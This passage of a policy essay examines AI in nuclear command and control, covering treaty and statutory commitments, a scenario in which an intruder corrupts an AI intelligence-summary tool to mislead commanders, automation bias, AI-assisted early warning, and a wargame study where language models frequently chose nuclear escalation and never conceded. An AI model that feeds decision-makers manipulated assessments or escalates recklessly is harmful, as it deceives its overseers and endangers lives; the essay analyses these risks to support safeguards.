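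Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022, when they said in a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The paper isn't binding, and Shanahan, who quotes it, points out that it never mentions AI. The word "informing" is still useful because it extends the commitment to warnings and assessments as well as the decision itself. The State Department put similar wording in a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

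Russia joined neither statement. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions are only recommendations.

The United States has a weak statute on this. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence policy act, declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. It sets no penalty, doesn't define a positive human action, and assigns no one to check compliance.

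A stronger rule has stalled. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next act that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft left out Senator Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate a final version. Even if the ban passes, it will bind only the United States, and War on the Rocks notes that the administration has refused to follow some of Congress's recent directions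 on defence.

US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, which Shanahan lists as managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces to carry them out. The Lima statement and the Senate draft deal with making decisions. An intruder who corrupted the monitoring or planning would not violate either one.

### A false summary and a genuine order

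Suppose two nuclear states are in a crisis, and one uses an AI tool to summarise intelligence for its commanders. An intruder has corrupted the tool so that it exaggerates the signs of a coming attack, but hasn't touched the warning system. Then a satellite registers sunlight as the exhaust of a few missiles.

Suppose a reading like this is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as on a night without one. If the officers had put the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 100,000, the reading would raise it to about 1%. If the false summaries had led them to put it at 1 in 100, the same reading would raise it to about 91%. The table shows how this mistake carries through the launch sequence.

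| Stage | What the person can check | Could they notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officers receive the satellite reading | Whether the satellite is working properly | They might spot the sensor error, but not the false summary |
| The commander judges whether an attack is under way | The reading, against recent intelligence | Yes, if someone has time to find the reports behind the summary |
| The leader confers with advisers | Whether the advisers agree | Probably not, because they may all have read the same summary |
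| Radar should now see any missiles | Whether it does | They would see that the alarm looks false, but not why they had believed it |
| The leader gives the order | The leader's own identity, with codes | No |
| The crews receive the order | Whether the message carries the right codes | No |

Radar is the best protection here. If radar detects 99% of real attacks and shows nothing, the officers' estimate of the probability that the attack is real falls from 91% to about 9%. A leader who waits for radar will probably not launch, but one who thinks the missiles came from a submarine near the coast may not feel able to wait.

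An attacker who wants to avoid retaliation would corrupt the tool in the opposite direction. This time the missiles are real, but weeks of reassuring summaries have kept the officers' estimate at 1 in 100,000 when it should be 1 in 100. The satellite reading leaves them at 1% instead of 91%, and they may not wake the president until radar confirms the attack, perhaps 15 minutes after launch. (This would work better for a few missiles aimed at a capital than for a mass launch, which satellites would register far more clearly.)

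In 1983, Stanislav Petrov doubted a warning of a missile attack partly because he didn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. False intelligence changes the context in which an officer judges such a warning, so one who reasoned as carefully as Petrov could reach the wrong answer.

### Why people may not question the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Shanahan expects it to be strongest in a crisis, when people are under great stress and have little time and ambiguous evidence. Shaw and colleagues add that a language model can produce a detailed, polished briefing instantly, so a president may assume that staff have put a lot of judgement into it. The president may never have practised a decision to use nuclear weapons, and would be choosing from a short list of prepared options that an opponent might be able to predict.

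The experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed thought that an opponent could target everything a president sees and hears, and several feared "good decisions based on bad information". False information could prompt a mistaken launch or make a president doubt reports of a real attack. It could also make a president doubt that the country's own forces were ready, reliable or loyal. Rumours and faked recordings might spread doubts about the forces without any intrusion.

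Such conversations led the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which published the report, to worry that a human in the loop "may be a necessary but insufficient approach". Isabelle Williams, a co-author of the report, was blunter in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), writing that questions of human control are insufficient because it isn't clear what meaningful control would be if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments or need AI to keep up with events that AI has sped up.

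The example supports both parts of NTI's position. Designers could program an automatic system to wait for radar too, but nobody would be there to notice something odd that they had not anticipated. The human is a real safeguard but is also the person the false summary is meant to fool.

It is hard to tell how much AI already shapes these assessments. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Six months earlier, Shanahan had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command system or its formal decision procedures. Both can be true, because much of Strategic Command's work is planning and data analysis.

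Shanahan worries most about this indirect influence because leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort and would let the commander in the example know which document to distrust. It would fail if the corrupted tool had been used several steps earlier, in a conventional intelligence system whose users never thought of it as part of nuclear decision-making.

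### Where AI could protect the decision

Shanahan thinks AI could add clear value at little risk in behind-the-scenes work such as warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific research. He acknowledges that many experts also expect it to improve early warning. But he thinks the danger of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing people's role in them, probably outweighs the benefits.

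*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, makes a more detailed case for using AI in early warning. It describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to help the Space Force discard false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of past launches, and identify sensors whose readings look faulty. Software like this might have caught the faulty chip of June 1980, though a much simpler check should have caught it too.

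Developers would have little real data for training software to detect a large nuclear attack, because nobody has ever launched one. They would have to invent examples, and software trained only on these might dismiss a real attack that looked different, which an attacker would try to make happen by disguising the attack.

Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule", under which several different models vote on a warning. If each of three models wrongly reports an attack in 1% of ambiguous cases, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in about 0.03% of those cases. Independent errors would require different developers and different training data, which is hard to arrange when a few companies dominate the field.

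AI might help more by finding intruders. If a government's monitors miss most cyberattacks, finding nothing gives it little reassurance during a war. If AI raised the share of attacks they detect from the 20% in the earlier example to 90%, finding nothing would cut a 30% suspicion of an attack to about 4%, instead of 26%. That would address Acton's worry about a state suspecting an attack it can't see. But a monitor that often raised false alarms would make the problem worse, and attackers would have reason to corrupt one with access to the whole network.

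Defenders could also protect people. Shirley Ann Jackson, a former president of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed planting decoys in commercial databases, such as the digital profile of a launch officer who doesn't exist. Anyone who tried to recruit or deceive the decoy would reveal that they were targeting launch officers. Decoys are particularly well suited to detecting AI-driven recruitment, because an AI that approaches thousands of people is likely to approach some decoys.

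Agahi warns against relying too heavily on any of these tools. She cites the US strike on the school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of acting on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them.

### Letting AI decide

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested what language models do when they make the nuclear decisions. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, against one another and against copies of themselves. The 21 games had 329 turns in total and covered seven kinds of crisis, including a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

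Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was accidental.

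In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

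GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Launch on warning is also a decision with a deadline, so a model that seemed restrained in tests without one might behave quite differently in the situation that matters most.

The headline figures are weaker evidence than they look. The rules gave territory to whichever side acted more aggressively, and a side that gained enough territory won outright, so using nuclear weapons was often a good strategy. People might have escalated too under those rules, but Payne had no human players for comparison. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding, that newer models would soon replace the ones tested, and that the effects of the deadlines are hard to separate from those of the scenarios they came with.

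The results are still a good reason not to hand the launch decision to a model, because they show how much its restraint can depend on how someone describes the situation to it. They don't show that a model would do worse than a president. Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and the better-known proposals for automation involve a fixed response to an attack. The usual argument for those proposals is that an automatic threat is more credible, but the British survey evidence on this was mixed.

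### Protections beyond the human

Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out new fail-safe reviews that cover AI. Fail-safe reviews are comprehensive, independent, periodic checks that a country's nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that testing can show whether a technology works, but she thinks these assumptions may no longer hold.

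Reviews would mainly help against infiltration, tampered parts and false information, because reviewers could trace the source of each claim in an assessment. They would do little against a missile aimed at the leader. Rivals couldn't verify the findings, but they wouldn't need to, because a review makes a country safer even if no other country does one. Finding qualified reviewers is a bigger problem. Williams notes that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which would test military AI under the Senate draft, faces a two-thirds cut in the latest budget request.

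Acton's proposal that nuclear states pledge to stay out of each other's command networks addresses covert infiltration. The pledge has a partial precedent in US treaties with Moscow, which since 1972 have included a promise not to interfere with the satellites and other means each side used to check compliance. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

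Verifying the pledge would be much harder than verifying those treaties, because no instrument can show that a rival has no secret access to a network. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. For example, inspectors could tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

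A state planning a disarming strike would ignore the pledge, since breaking it would be minor compared with the attack. The pledge might restrain a government that only wanted to spy, or that wanted an option it never expected to use. If Acton is right that mistakes made out of fear are the main danger, intrusions by such a government are the ones most worth preventing. But the government would have to give up intelligence about whether its rival was preparing to launch, which may be why it would refuse to make the pledge.

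Separating nuclear from conventional networks would reduce entanglement and the risk of malware spreading between them. Fewer people and programs would have access to the nuclear networks. But separation would cost money and leave fewer backup routes, which could make it easier to cut off communication with the nuclear forces. Other states could count new satellites but couldn't see what messages they carried, so they would have to take much of the separation on trust.

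The United States is moving toward closer integration of its nuclear and conventional systems. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's strategy for linking data across its forces includes nuclear command, control and communications. In October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces praised AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to the Arms Control Association.

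More time to decide would help most against false warnings and manipulated assessments. In the example, waiting for an explosion would remove nearly all the doubt left after the radar check. A country that waits might lose its silo-based missiles, but this matters less if it has submarines at sea.

Waiting to launch gives an attacker longer to kill the leaders or cut their communications. A government that intends to wait therefore needs successors who can give the order, which brings back the risks of delegation. Other states can't verify a promise to wait, though they could verify physical steps such as storing warheads away from their missiles. Those steps would slow retaliation and put the warheads in a few places that an attacker could hit. Even without them, keeping the promise would protect a country from its own mistakes, whether or not its rivals believed it.
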